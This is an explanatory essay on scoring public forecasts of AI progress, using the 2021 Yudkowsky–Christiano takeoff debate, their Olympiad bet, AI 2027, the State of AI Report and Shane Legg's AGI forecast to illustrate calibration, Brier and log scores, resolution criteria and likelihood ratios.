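# Public forecasts and bets as evidence of who can predict AI progress

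## How forecasts are scored, and the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, what they will cost or earn, or how quickly they will change the economy. Governments, companies and researchers plan around such forecasts, but forecasters disagree widely. A natural way to choose between them is to check how their earlier forecasts turned out. This works well for the weather, because forecasts can be checked every day and a forecaster soon has hundreds of results.

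Scoring works badly for the questions about AI that people most want answered, because each one settles late and only once. Two examples are when AI systems will match human experts at most kinds of work, and whether the rest of the change will then take decades, years or days. In a 2018 essay called "Takeoff Speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turned the question about speed into a checkable statement, that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's summary of the dispute that followed, world output currently doubles about every 25 years, and forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines probability forecasts, gave Christiano's statement a 69% chance of being true. Nobody can score that forecast until world output is growing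 far faster than it does now, and even then there will be only one result to score.

Anyone who wants to show before then that their forecasts deserve attention needs questions that resolve sooner and a way to score the forecasts. Christiano and Yudkowsky, his best-known opponent, found in 2021 that they needed both.

### The exchange of November 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI researcher who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. On 14 September 2021 he wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The two then argued in a chat for about two hours. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2021), where Yudkowsky worked, posted the transcript on 22 November under the title "Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss 'Takeoff Speeds'", and the argument continued in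 the comments.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano argues that AI systems become more useful in steps, and that each step earns money and attracts more investment. If a system can eventually improve itself beyond human control in a day, he expects that years earlier another system could have done so in a month. He therefore gives low probabilities to large jumps in most things that people measure. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still put about a one in three chance on a fast takeoff.

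Yudkowsky expects AI to cross a threshold. He compares it to a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently when each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last than when it is 0.999 times as large, even though the two designs are almost the same. He thinks the consequences people care about can arrive all at once even if the underlying trends are smooth. He also expects regulation to keep earlier, weaker AI out of much of the economy, so that world output stays on trend until the world ends abruptly. When asked whether a particular trend will hold over the next few years, he tends to say that it might or might not.

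The quarrel over forecasting began when Yudkowsky wrote in his commentary that people who accept arguments like Christiano's are the sort who get caught "flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, AI systems that respectively played Go, wrote text and predicted the shapes of proteins far better than most observers had expected. Christiano thought this was condescending and wrong. He argued that if one view had made these events less surprising than the other, the two views must differ in what they predict, and that they should write the difference down before the next such event. He offered to bet on any topic related to AI, science or technology, and to let Yudkowsky pick. He suggested starting with scores on AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) one, two and five years ahead, total investment in AI research, the value of AI companies, and several other quantities. He said that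 if Yudkowsky's forecasts proved about as good as his own where the two disagreed, he would take Yudkowsky's view more seriously.

Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano had little to bet on, because both were liable to forecast the near future by extending straight-line trends for as long as those trends held. He said Christiano could start building a reputation immediately, without an opponent, by writing down what he found bold and predictable about the next five years. He gave the example of Dario Amodei, who had worked on language models at OpenAI and who, Yudkowsky said, had predicted the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

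Christiano replied that most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky were more modest than that, and that his own predictions all felt boring to him. If, for example, Yudkowsky gives a certain kind of surprise a 20% chance and Christiano gives it 5%, Christiano has nothing striking to announce, since his forecast is that probably nothing unusual will happen. He added that he understood how to compare two forecasters much better than how to judge one on an absolute scale.

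Yudkowsky was right that publishing a forecast requires nobody else's consent, and that saying after an event that one was not surprised is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Christiano had a real difficulty too, because a list of unexciting forecasts that all come true looks the same whether the author saw something others missed or wrote down what everybody believed. They eventually found one bet, on an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The bet required numerical forecasts from both of them, and for much of the exchange only Christiano was offering any.

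### From an opinion to a score

In one comment Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't be especially surprised" if machine translation jumped to areas where it had not worked before. Christiano replied that he was not sure what this meant. It might mean a chance of 10% or 50%, so a reader five years later could not tell whether the remark had been good. A probability forecast avoids this problem by stating how likely an event is, such as "there is an 80% chance that an AI system will score above 90% on this benchmark by 31 December".

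Bettors usually express a probability as odds, the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and 60% is odds of 3 to 2. Odds show how much a person should be willing to stake. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely should risk up to $4 to win $1, while someone who thinks it is 60% likely should risk no more than $1.50. If they bet against each other at 2 to 1, which lies between their odds, both can expect to gain.

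The event also needs resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether it happened. For the benchmark forecast, they would specify which version of the test counts, who runs it, how many attempts the system gets and whether it may search the web. Without them, both sides can claim the result. Christiano suggested watching for a year in which world output grows by 10%, as a sign that his view was coming true. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude growth on paper during the recovery from a pandemic, when output can rise quickly because the previous year was bad. Without that exclusion, the forecast could resolve as "yes" for a reason unrelated to AI.

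Once a forecaster has made many forecasts, other people can check their calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match what happened. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Ten forecasts are too few to expose anything but gross errors. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, seven will happen on average, but the chance of exactly seven is only about 27%, and the chance of between five and nine is about 92%.

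A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. One forecaster says 30% every morning. A second says 60% on half the mornings, and it rains on 60% of those days. On the other half, the second forecaster says 0%, and it never rains. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

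The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25. In the town above, the forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21 in the long run, and the better informed one averages 0.12.

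The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if that probability was 100% and negative otherwise, so higher is better. In base 2, a forecast of 50% always scores −1. The table shows both scores for two people who forecast the same event, one at 80% and the other at 60%.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if the event happens | Log score if it does not |
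|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.32 | −2.32 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.74 | −1.32 |

The more confident forecaster does better if the event happens but loses by a wider margin if it does not, which stops people from gaining by exaggeration. For example, a forecaster who privately believes 60% might consider saying 80% to look bold. By that forecaster's own beliefs, saying 80% gives an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, while saying 60% gives 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which is better. Saying 60% also gives a better expected log score, −0.97 compared with −1.12 for 80%.

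The result holds for every probability. If a person believes *p* and states *q*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The rest, (*q* − *p*)², penalizes misstatement and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The expected log score, *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), is also highest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper.

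Some reasonable-looking rules don't favor honest forecasts. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, not squared, the person who believes 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%. Under that rule, any forecaster whose belief isn't exactly 50% would do best to state 100% or 0%.

The two scores differ most over events that a forecaster thinks very unlikely. If such an event happens, a person who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a person who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, but their log scores are −6.64 and −9.97. A forecaster who said 0% gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset. Arguments about AI often depend on events that one side considers close to impossible, and if those events happen, forecasters with nearly equal Brier scores can have very different log scores.

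### Skill, comparison, and the view behind a forecast

People who ask for a forecast may want to know whether the forecaster is good in general, which of two forecasters is better, or whether the view of AI behind the forecast is right. These questions need different evidence. Part of the trouble in 2021 seems to have been that Yudkowsky recommended a way to show general skill while Christiano asked for a comparison, and both hoped to learn something about the future of AI.

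Demonstrating general forecasting skill takes a long list of forecasts. The pseudonymous blogger Jotto999, who had told Yudkowsky in the comments "Log score or it didn't happen", set out conditions for such a list in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). The forecaster must record the forecasts beforehand, word them so that people agree on whether the event happened, give probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking. The scores must also be compared with a baseline, a simple forecast that a skilled person should be able to beat. Without one, someone could score very well without showing any skill by forecasting every day that the world economy has a 99.9% chance of not doubling this year. Market prices are a hard baseline to beat. Christiano expected shares in the chipmaker Nvidia to do worse than those of other companies exposed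 to AI. Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast, but said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. Christiano volunteered that he had lost the same bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%.

Two people's forecasts can be compared even when neither person has much of a record, but both need to answer the same questions. Christiano asked what he would learn if he published his own forecasts and two out of twenty surprising events happened. He would learn very little from that alone. But if he had given each event a 5% chance and Yudkowsky had given each 20%, Christiano's average Brier score would be 0.0925 and Yudkowsky's 0.1000. Christiano would be slightly ahead, although the actual frequency of 10% was between their two forecasts. Questions on which they gave the same probability would add nothing to the comparison.

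Testing a view requires still more, because a person can win such a comparison for reasons that have little to do with the view. Christiano said he expected to beat Yudkowsky partly because he knew more about modern AI. To reduce this effect, he wanted to publish forecasts with their reasons, let informed readers point out missing facts, and revise the forecasts before making them final. He also expected the objection that he might well be better at forecasting benchmarks and revenue, but that this had no bearing on how AI would behave once it was far more capable. He said his near-term forecasts came from the same beliefs as his expectations about advanced AI, so a string of failures would count against both. Christiano could accept it if Yudkowsky's view implied nothing different about the near term, but then neither man should cite near-term events as a success for Yudkowsky's view or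 a failure for Christiano's.

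## Publishing forecasts that others can check

A forecaster who follows Yudkowsky's advice and publishes without an opponent still has to show strangers that the record is real. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 imagines a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be near, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Because the pundit has given no date, probability or definition, nothing that happens can count against the warning. Jotto999 excludes this kind of record by requiring that forecasts be recorded in advance, unambiguous, numerical and numerous.

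The number of forecasts needed to rule out luck depends on the error a reader wants to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 25 unrelated events an 80% chance, and a reader suspects that such events happen only 60% of the time. The reader decides to trust the forecaster if at least 18 of them happen. The forecaster will fail this test about 11% of the time if the 80% is accurate, and pass it about 15% of the time if the true rate is 60%. With 100 events and a pass mark of 71, both rates fall below 2%. Events that share a cause, such as high scores by one new AI system on five benchmarks, provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated events.

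### Turning a claim into a question

The practical way to reach such numbers is to forecast questions that settle within one to three years. Some people object that short-range questions can't show how well a forecaster judges events decades away. Jotto999 concedes that people who are well calibrated over three years may do no better than chance over thirty, but expects that anyone who does better will come from that group. The essay offers no data for this, though there seems little reason to look for good long-range forecasters among people who forecast badly at short range.

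The forecaster then has to write the resolution criteria and name the source that will settle the question. Many published claims about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, have neither. In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing agents that could order a burrito or sum a month's expenses but would "struggle to get widespread usage". The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that the agents had struggled. That is probably fair, but the scenario had set no level of use that would have made the claim false.

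A first attempt to turn the claim into a forecast for 2027 might read: "No major retailer will get more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents in 2027. Probability: 90%." It has a date, a threshold and a probability, but two people could still disagree about the result. If a customer asks an agent to find running shoes and then pays on the retailer's own site, one person may count the sale as the agent's and the other as the customer's. If retailers keep the figure private, one may say the forecast succeeded because nobody has shown that a retailer passed 5%, while the other may say the result is unknown.

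A second version closes both gaps:

> Will any of the ten US retailers with the largest online sales in 2026, according to the ranking linked here, state in a company filing or earnings call by 31 March 2028 that AI agents placed more than 5% of its online orders in any quarter of 2027? An order counts if software submits the payment without the customer opening the retailer's site or app. The forecast is a 4% probability of yes.

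This precise wording makes the question depend partly on what retailers choose to disclose, so the forecaster's 4% has to allow for agents becoming popular without retailers reporting it. A second question that relies on a different source, such as a repeated consumer survey, would help to separate low use from non-disclosure. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists every forecast from that annual review of AI research and industry, includes a similar forecast that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from "agentic checkout" while advertising spending on AI agents reached $5 billion. The forecast did not define "major", but the word "report" means that non-disclosure counts as a no. The State of AI Report marked the forecast a miss because it could establish neither figure.

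A forecast with a precise threshold is still hard to check if nobody knows where to look for the evidence. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), a blogger grades their own forecast that a post written by AI would get at least 30 upvotes on the discussion forum LessWrong. The blogger gave it "probably D" because they had seen no such post, but admitted to not having looked very hard. If the 2022 forecast had named a search method, the blogger would have known how to check it.

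Forecasts of dramatic events also need clear criteria. The Metaculus question on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of mental work people do, had ambiguities that could have prevented it from resolving, and a forecaster, Matthew Barnett, had to propose clarifications. Jotto999 reports that several people see no risk of ambiguity in AGI forecasts because they think everyone will know AGI when it comes. One of the nine forecasts that the State of AI Report leaves open for the coming year is just "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI.

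### Numbers, baselines and revisions

For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster states one probability. Asking an easier and a harder question about the same subject often helps. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this for five subjects, including video games and mathematics. For each subject, it gives one task that the author thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one at about 20%. One of the 80% tasks was to match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or another game of similar difficulty. The conditions exclude special training for the game and limit how much the surrounding software may help, but two graders could still disagree about how well an ordinary ten-year-old plays.

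Forecasters who predict a quantity, such as a company's revenue, can show their uncertainty by giving a range instead of a single best guess. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that revenue will be below $60 billion, a 50% chance that it will be below $80 billion, and a 90% chance that it will be below $120 billion. Readers can score each of these as a separate yes-or-no forecast, using the Brier score. Over many such forecasts, about one result in ten should fall below the lowest figure and about one in ten above the highest.

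Forecasters should publish a baseline with the forecast, because if they pick it afterwards they can choose one that is easy to beat. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-repair problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, the best actual score was 74.5%, so the scenario was off by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 2.5. But the market value of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between the scenario's publication and October 2025, and a forecast of no change would have missed that badly. Because a baseline can do well on one question and poorly on the next, it takes a whole set of questions to show whether a forecaster does better than the baseline.

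The forecasts then need to be stored where nobody can change the text unnoticed. This can be a forecasting site that stores each dated entry, a public archive copy, or a code repository that keeps old versions. A forecaster who has to keep a prediction private can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string computed from the text. If anyone alters the text, its hash will no longer match the published one, so a match proves that the text existed when the hash was published. The forecaster should also disclose how many predictions they have kept private, because a matching hash doesn't rule out others.

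Correcting a published claim openly does no harm. Jotto999 wrote that Yudkowsky had "claimed" to have a great forecasting record. After a reader objected that the quotations didn't support this, Jotto999 crossed out "claimed" but left it visible, and put "implied" beside it.

Forecasts also change, and should, but without a log the public remembers whichever version suits the speaker. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces the statements of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's head. In December 2025 he said that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or possibly sooner, and his latest estimate is 2028 or 2029. Those are large changes for ten months, and the article gives no probability for any of the estimates. He also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public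 take the technology more seriously, which is a reason not to treat an interview as a forecast.

Forecasters should also say in advance how revisions will count toward their score. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance for eleven months, raises it to 95% in the twelfth, and the event then happens. If only the last forecast counts, the Brier score is an excellent 0.0025. If each month counts equally, it is 0.59, much worse than if the forecaster had said 50% all year.

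The last step is to grade every item, including the embarrassing ones, on a date that is fixed at the start and falls after the events. In 2025, the State of AI Report forecast that local opposition to data centers would sway certain American elections in 2026. It marked this forecast a "partial" before the November elections had taken place, when it would have been better to leave it open.

Having an outsider grade a forecast reduces the temptation to score it generously, especially if the grader commits to rules. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. The grader judged three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

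### What four published forecasts let readers check

Few public forecasts about AI meet all these requirements. The table compares four prominent ones: Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like"; *AI 2027*, which had Kokotajlo as lead author; the yearly predictions in the State of AI Report (2026); and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's forecast of human-level AI by about 2028.

| Forecast | Dates | Probabilities | Resolution criteria | Grading so far |
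|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What 2026 looks like" | A year for each group of events | None | None | An outside reader, and the author in an interview |
| *AI 2027* | Parts of a year | None on the graded claims | Numbers for some claims | Its authors |
| State of AI Report | About twelve months ahead | None | In the wording of some predictions | Its authors, every year |
| Legg's forecast | 2028 | 50%, with a wider range in earlier versions | None at first, and a rough test since 2025 | Not yet due |

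Kokotajlo published his essay in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It tells a story of the years 2022 to 2026, in which each year's events follow from those of the year before. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", then immediately lists exceptions. The essay predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda didn't arrive.

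*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) divides the story's first three years into 35 claims. Its yearly figures add up to 19 claims graded totally correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 totally wrong. The share of totally correct claims fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and counted "the hype is building" as one of the claims. The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). These ratings are a sensible substitute for a baseline, but a grader who already knows what happened can easily misjudge how hard it was to foresee.

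One of the claims that impressed this grader most was that companies would not produce AI models in 2024 that were substantially bigger than the previous year's. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, described the same claim to Kokotajlo as one that had failed, since companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed. Both verdicts are defensible because the claim didn't specify how much bigger counts as "substantially" bigger.

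Kokotajlo had trouble grading himself too. He told Collier that his claims about new chip factories were too optimistic but "insufficiently quantitative" to say by how much. He conceded that his propaganda prediction was wrong, then said the effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone realizing it. He had also predicted that a LessWrong post written mostly by AI would score above 100 points. This was easy to check, but both he and Collier relied on memory and said they didn't think it had happened.

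Even the number of predictions in a story is uncertain. The outside grader asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to extract them, and it returned 29. The grader accepted 23, including two they had overlooked.

### What a scenario adds to a list

Despite these problems, a scenario can show how events are connected and why the forecaster expects them, which a list of probabilities leaves out. Suppose a list gives a 50% chance that the chip shortage ends next year and a 50% chance that companies stop building bigger models. The chance of both could be anything from 0%, if the two never happen together, to 50%, if they always do, and a reader can't tell which from the list. In Kokotajlo's story, the shortage eases in 2024 because the industry has had time to build new factories, and he explicitly rules out falling demand as the cause, so a reader who disagrees can see which part of the reasoning they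 dispute.

Writing the story can also change the author's mind. Kokotajlo told Collier that a future that looks absurd in outline sometimes turns out to be plausible once every step is written down. At other times, he said, the author finds plot holes that nobody can fix. He only thought to ask how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings, he said, when he reached that part of the story. He thinks scenarios complement ordinary forecasts and encourages people to make both.

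The same connections make a scenario hard to score. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from those before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true, so a reader who requires all ten will reject most good scenarios. Readers can instead give credit for each step, but then they have to decide how many steps there are and how much credit a late or partial success deserves, and the steps have no stated probabilities to score. An author can avoid much of this difficulty by attaching a short list of dated, numerical forecasts to the story.

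*AI 2027* made its scenario partly checkable by including numbers for quantities such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. Its authors estimate a "pace of progress" rather than marking each number right or wrong. The pace is 1 if reality keeps up with the scenario, and 0.5 if, for example, a quantity takes a year to double when the scenario had it doubling in six months. This suits a scenario well, because a scenario can have the right events in the right order and still move too fast.

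In February 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65%. It grouped the predictions by subject and combined the results for each group, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. When it averaged the 15 predictions individually, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. It preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected and which it considered less informative than what AI systems can do. That is a good reason, but the choice lowers the headline figure by ten points or more, and readers could rely on such a figure more easily if forecasters published the weights along with the forecasts.

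One result depends on which forecast counts as the original. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in the time a person would need, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasting calculation behind *AI 2027*. It was 0.66 times as fast as in the curve readers originally saw, which contained an error. The authors disclosed both figures. A track record should use the curve readers saw, even if the error was only in how the curve was drawn.

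The AI Futures Project's score of 17% for how much AI speeds up AI research is harder to interpret. After publishing the scenario, the group learned of a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. It explained that its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 had been too high, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original one for early 2025. Progress measured from the original estimate therefore looked close to zero. One of the graders confirmed in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because they had revised the starting level, and much less because AI had improved more slowly than they expected. The grader also explained that the 80% score for company finances is an average of two predictions, and that revenue was ahead of the scenario. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about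 $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also rated most of the scenario's predictions without numbers as on pace. The authors acknowledged that their description of how companies write rules for an AI model's behavior was already true when they published it, and that the leading companies were within about two months of each other, while the scenario had put the leader three to nine months ahead. But phrases such as "seems fairly accurate" give an outsider little to test. A reader of the forum copy objected that claims about whether AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, can't be graded until something goes wrong.

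A pace of 65% also doesn't show whether the forecast was well calibrated. The scenario gave a single path with no range around it, so a reader can't tell whether the result should have surprised its authors. They used the result to adjust their expectations. At 65% of the original speed, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

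### Yearly predictions and a long-standing date

The State of AI Report comes closer to a conventional track record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition marks each one as a hit, partial or miss and gives a reason. It counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. That is 48% if only hits count, or 57% if partials earn half a point. The two scores differ more for the latest batch, which had two hits, five partials and three misses, or 20% and 45%.

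Because the original claims and the reasons appear side by side, readers can mark the predictions again. Some verdicts look generous. In 2021 the authors predicted that small models would match the record of 90.88% on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They marked this a hit because a Google model scored 89.53% with about a fifth as many parameters. That model met neither condition, and the report's own definition allows at most a partial when a result approaches a threshold without crossing it.

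The State of AI Report says it never edits a prediction after publication. However, it lists a 2023 prediction that a large AI company "acquires or builds" a maker of chips for running AI models, with a note that the 2024 edition broadened the wording to that phrase. It marked the prediction a hit, citing reports that the head of OpenAI was raising money and that large cloud companies were designing their own chips.

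The lack of probabilities is a larger gap. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong standard because most of their predictions concern unusual events, and someone who predicted nothing unusual would score well while saying little. They are right, but without probabilities readers can't tell whether 48% is good. It would mean the authors were too cautious if they had privately given each event a 30% chance, and badly overconfident if they had given each 80%. Adding a probability to each prediction would take only a few characters.

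Legg has given probabilities for many years, though for only one main event, the arrival of human-level AI. Al Fin (2009) reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg expected it around 2025 to 2028 and was 90% confident it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving the forecast unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates, with a mean of 2028 and a peak of 2025. In a written interview from the same period, he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

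These versions have similar medians but give different probabilities to late dates. If we count from the date of the blog post, a log-normal curve with that mean and peak reaches 50% in about 2027 and leaves less than 1% for the years after 2050, whereas Legg left 10% for those years in the interview. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2050, his log score will depend heavily on which version is scored.

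Legg's 2011 post also contained a shorter-term forecast, of an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. After eight years, a LessWrong reader observed that separate systems could do each of these things but that nobody seemed to have combined them. Others later suggested that Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system, met the description about three years late. This near miss is better evidence about Legg's foresight than repeated statements of the 2028 date, because people can now compare it with what happened.

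Legg has since changed the wording of his main forecast. He originally wrote of "human level" AI, a term he called rather vague in the interview. AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reported that in March 2024 he described AGI as a system with the kinds of mental ability that people have, and perhaps more, and still gave even odds of reaching it by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that by December 2025 he was giving 50% to "minimal AGI", meaning an agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

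Legg has kept his forecast for about fifteen years if "human level" in 2011 meant what he now calls minimal AGI, but his expected date has moved later, into the early 2030s, if it meant full AGI. His 2024 definition sounds closer to minimal AGI, but the older statements are too vague to tell which he meant.

The Decoder also describes a test that Legg proposed. An AI system would have to pass a broad set of ordinary human tasks, and teams with full access to it would then have to search for months without finding a weak point. This is a step towards resolution criteria, although someone still has to choose the tasks, the teams and the length of the search.

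Such criteria are already needed. In September 2026 Legg said he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done. Even if everyone eventually agrees on whether AGI arrived by 2028, a 50% forecast gets the same score either way, so Legg can gain credit only by comparison with people who gave a very different probability. When he first published the date, many of those people thought AGI was fifty to a hundred years away.

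## Calculating how much a bet can show

When two people give different probabilities for the same event, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the outcome favors one forecaster over the other. If the event happens, the ratio is the probability one of them gave it divided by the probability the other gave it. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is calculated the same way from the probabilities they gave to its not happening. For example, Legg gave human-level AI by 2028 a 50% chance. If someone else gave it 90%, the outcome would favor that person by 1.8 to 1 if it arrived by then, and Legg by 5 to 1 if it didn't.

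Ratios from separate questions multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. A ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit of evidence, 4 to 1 is two bits, and 8 to 1 is three. The number of bits is also the difference between the two forecasters' log scores in base 2. In the earlier example, one person forecast an event at 80% and another at 60%. If the event happened, their scores would be −0.32 and −0.74, so the more confident forecaster would gain 0.42 bits over the other.

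### The terms of the Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high school students. Contestants try to solve three problems a day for two days, with 4.5 hours each day, and graders give each proof up to seven points. Epoch AI (2025), a research institute that studies AI trends, says roughly the top 8% win gold. In seven of the previous ten years, winning gold took full marks on five problems, and in the other three years four were enough.

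Christiano set out the bet in February 2022 in the post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before one of the contests of 2022 to 2025 would win gold at that contest within the human time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which is too open-ended to score. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit if he won, so Christiano invited him to name a higher figure in advance. At 30%, Yudkowsky would have gained 1.9 bits if the event happened, but Christiano would have gained 0.4 bit if it didn't. Christiano emailed him about it and then treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

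Early in the 2021 discussion, Christiano had first given less than a 4% chance of success by the end of 2025, but he raised his estimate after looking at old problems and the scores that had earned medals. Against 4%, a win for Yudkowsky would have provided two bits of evidence instead of one. Christiano later observed that he had made this change within a week and without seeing any progress in AI, so it wasn't really about AI forecasting. He blamed his early mistake on overrating the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well.

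The deadline was also ambiguous. Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's forecast required the AI to exist before the contest in July. In January 2025 people argued over the difference on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, under the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Some thought a new system could still qualify by solving the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. Christiano replied that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest.

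Christiano later posted full terms on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A solution had to be fully correct to count. The system could write proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. It could draft many proofs of a problem, but it had to choose one to submit. Companies could grade their own results if the grading looked defensible. Christiano added that he would have given about 10%, not 8%, if companies had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Under those terms, a yes would have earned Yudkowsky 0.68 bit.

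### From one answer to an expected amount

At 8% and 16%, the two possible results are worth very different amounts:

- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If no AI does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bit.

The bet is lopsided as evidence because both men expected the answer to be no. Yudkowsky gave himself an 84% chance of losing, so a loss would hardly have counted against him.

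To decide whether a bet is worth making, we need to know how much it will show on average. Suppose one forecaster's probability, *p*, is right, and the other's is *q*. The expected information is the number of bits each result gives the first forecaster, weighted by how often that result occurs:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

If Yudkowsky's 16% is right, he gains one bit 16% of the time and loses 0.13 bit the other 84%, for an average gain of 0.050 bit. If Christiano's 8% is right, he loses one bit 8% of the time and gains 0.13 bit the other 92%, for an average gain of 0.041 bit. This average gain, *D*, is never negative, and it is zero only when the two forecasts are equal. A forecaster whose probability is right should therefore expect to gain from any disagreement, although the gain may be tiny.

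Suppose a reader who starts out undecided wants the evidence to favor one of two forecasters by 20 to 1 before siding with that forecaster. This takes 4.3 bits of evidence and would make the reader about 95% confident. The table shows roughly how many independent questions would supply that much on average. If an event happens, the evidence favors the forecaster who gave it the higher probability. Otherwise, it favors the other one.

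| The two forecasts | Bits if it happens | Bits if it does not | Expected bits per question | Questions for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 16% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 87 to 106 |
| 50% and 60% | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 147 to 149 |
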